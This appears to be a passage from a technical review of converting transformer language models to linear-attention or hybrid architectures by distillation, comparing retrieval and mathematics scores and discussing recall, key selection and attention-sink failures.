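| Converted model | Original model | Retrieval before | Retrieval after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
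|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0% | 0.1% | 49.0% | 10.6% |
| Llamba-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | 94.1% | 0.7% | 30.5% | 14.3% |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8% | 67.9% | 36.0% | 21.6% |
| HypeNet-5B | Qwen3-4B | 99.9% | 58.0% | 58.5% | 6.4% |
| Raje and colleagues' model | Qwen3-4B, with written reasoning | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.1% | 67.6% |
| Raje and colleagues' model | MiMo-7B | 97.0% | 97.7% | 77.3% | 72.2% |

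QRWKV6 and Llamba keep no softmax attention, while the others are hybrids that keep some. Raje and colleagues kept softmax attention in every fourth layer (9 of 36) and replaced the rest with Gated DeltaNet.

They attribute much of the earlier failure to the training texts. A student that learns only from fixed texts never sees the consequences of its own mistakes. When it generates text, one wrong token changes the stored sum and with it every later prediction. They therefore let the student write its own continuations, $y_1, \dots, y_H$, and had the teacher score each position. The loss reverses the earlier KL divergence and averages it over the student's text:

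$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_y \hat p_t(y) \log \frac{\hat p_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

Here $p_t$ and $\hat p_t$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $t$, given what the student has generated so far. The continuations start at 512 tokens, and their length doubles each time progress stalls, up to about 32,000. This stage used 2 billion of the 3 billion training tokens.

In mathematics, a controlled comparison supports the explanation. After 400 million tokens of this stage, the converted Qwen3-4B solved 33.3% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The same student solved 17.1% when trained on fixed texts and 17.5% when trained on the teacher's solutions.

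The perfect retrieval scores warrant more caution because Raje and colleagues trained the student partly on similar artificial retrieval tasks of up to 32,000 tokens. The converted MiMo-7B even beat its teacher on one kind of retrieval, 100% to 76.2%. On short common-sense questions, the two converted models kept only 87% and 94% of their teachers' performance.

### Exact recall and copying

Tests clearly show that the distilled models fail at exact recall. QRWKV6 found none of the single facts, even in texts of 4,000 tokens, and Llamba-3B found 2%. Both the training and the attention mechanism are probably responsible, because linear models trained from scratch do considerably better. Von Oswald and colleagues' first-layer result is cleaner evidence that copying is hard to convert to linear attention, since they changed only that layer, but it comes from artificial sequences.

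Zhang and colleagues suspect that the drop on MMLU is also partly a retrieval failure. To answer, a model has to find the letter beside the right option, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads select an option by attending to it. Adding about 10,000 multiple-choice examples to the training raised the score only from 52.8% to 54.5%. That gain could have come from practice with the format, so the link between the MMLU drop and retrieval is an inference.

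Keeping some softmax layers closes most of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues left the first 16 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers unchanged and converted the rest to linear attention, the model scored 65.8% on MMLU, close to the original 66.6%. The conversion used only the output-matching stage and 20 million tokens.

### Selection among similar keys

Retrieval gets harder if the text contains several similar facts under different keys and the question asks for one of them. At 32,000 tokens, Raje and colleagues found:

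| Converted model | One hidden fact | One fact among several similar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra-Llama-8B | 74% | 27% |
| HypeNet-5B | 96% | 28% |
| Raje and colleagues' Qwen3-4B | 100% | 99.6% |
| Raje and colleagues' MiMo-7B | 100% | 83.8% |

All the original models scored at least 99% on the harder task except MiMo-7B, at 92.8%. HypeNet can evidently find a fact in a long text but often can't pick the right one from several.

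We would expect this failure if linear attention gives similar keys similar weights, and the larger errors in heads with sharp attention also suggest this explanation. These studies measured the failure, but none traced a wrong answer to a particular head's weights, so the cause is still an inference.

The retained softmax layers could make the selection, but the model has to learn to use them that way. HypeNet has such layers and still fails, whereas Raje and colleagues trained their retained layers together with the new ones and recovered nearly everything in Qwen3-4B. Their experiments don't separate the effect of the retained layers from the effect of training on retrieval.

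### Heads that relied on a default position

Heads that depend on a default position are expected to fail after distillation, but so far this is only an inference. With Hedgehog features, the product for any source token is at most 2. If the BOS token reaches that maximum and 10,000 other tokens have products of 0.001 each, the others add up to 10 and take 83% of the attention. The head then writes a blend of irrelevant tokens, whereas a dormant softmax head would write almost nothing.

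The softmax window doesn't prevent this, because the BOS token leaves the window after 64 tokens. Gated DeltaNet avoids the problem. It has no denominator, and Raje and colleagues' version has an output gate, so a head doesn't need a default position in order to write nothing. A student trained on outputs could learn to use the gate this way, but the published results don't show whether it does.

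The closest experiment limited attention in three quarters of the layers to a window of the last 256 tokens plus the first four tokens of the text, which commonly serve as attention sinks. The other layers kept full softmax attention. Without distillation, both models found none of the single facts at 32,000 tokens, and Qwen3-4B's score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 96.4% to 17.4%. Keeping the sinks was clearly not enough to preserve performance, but the limited layers also lost access to the tokens between the sinks and the window, so the result is weak evidence about default positions themselves.
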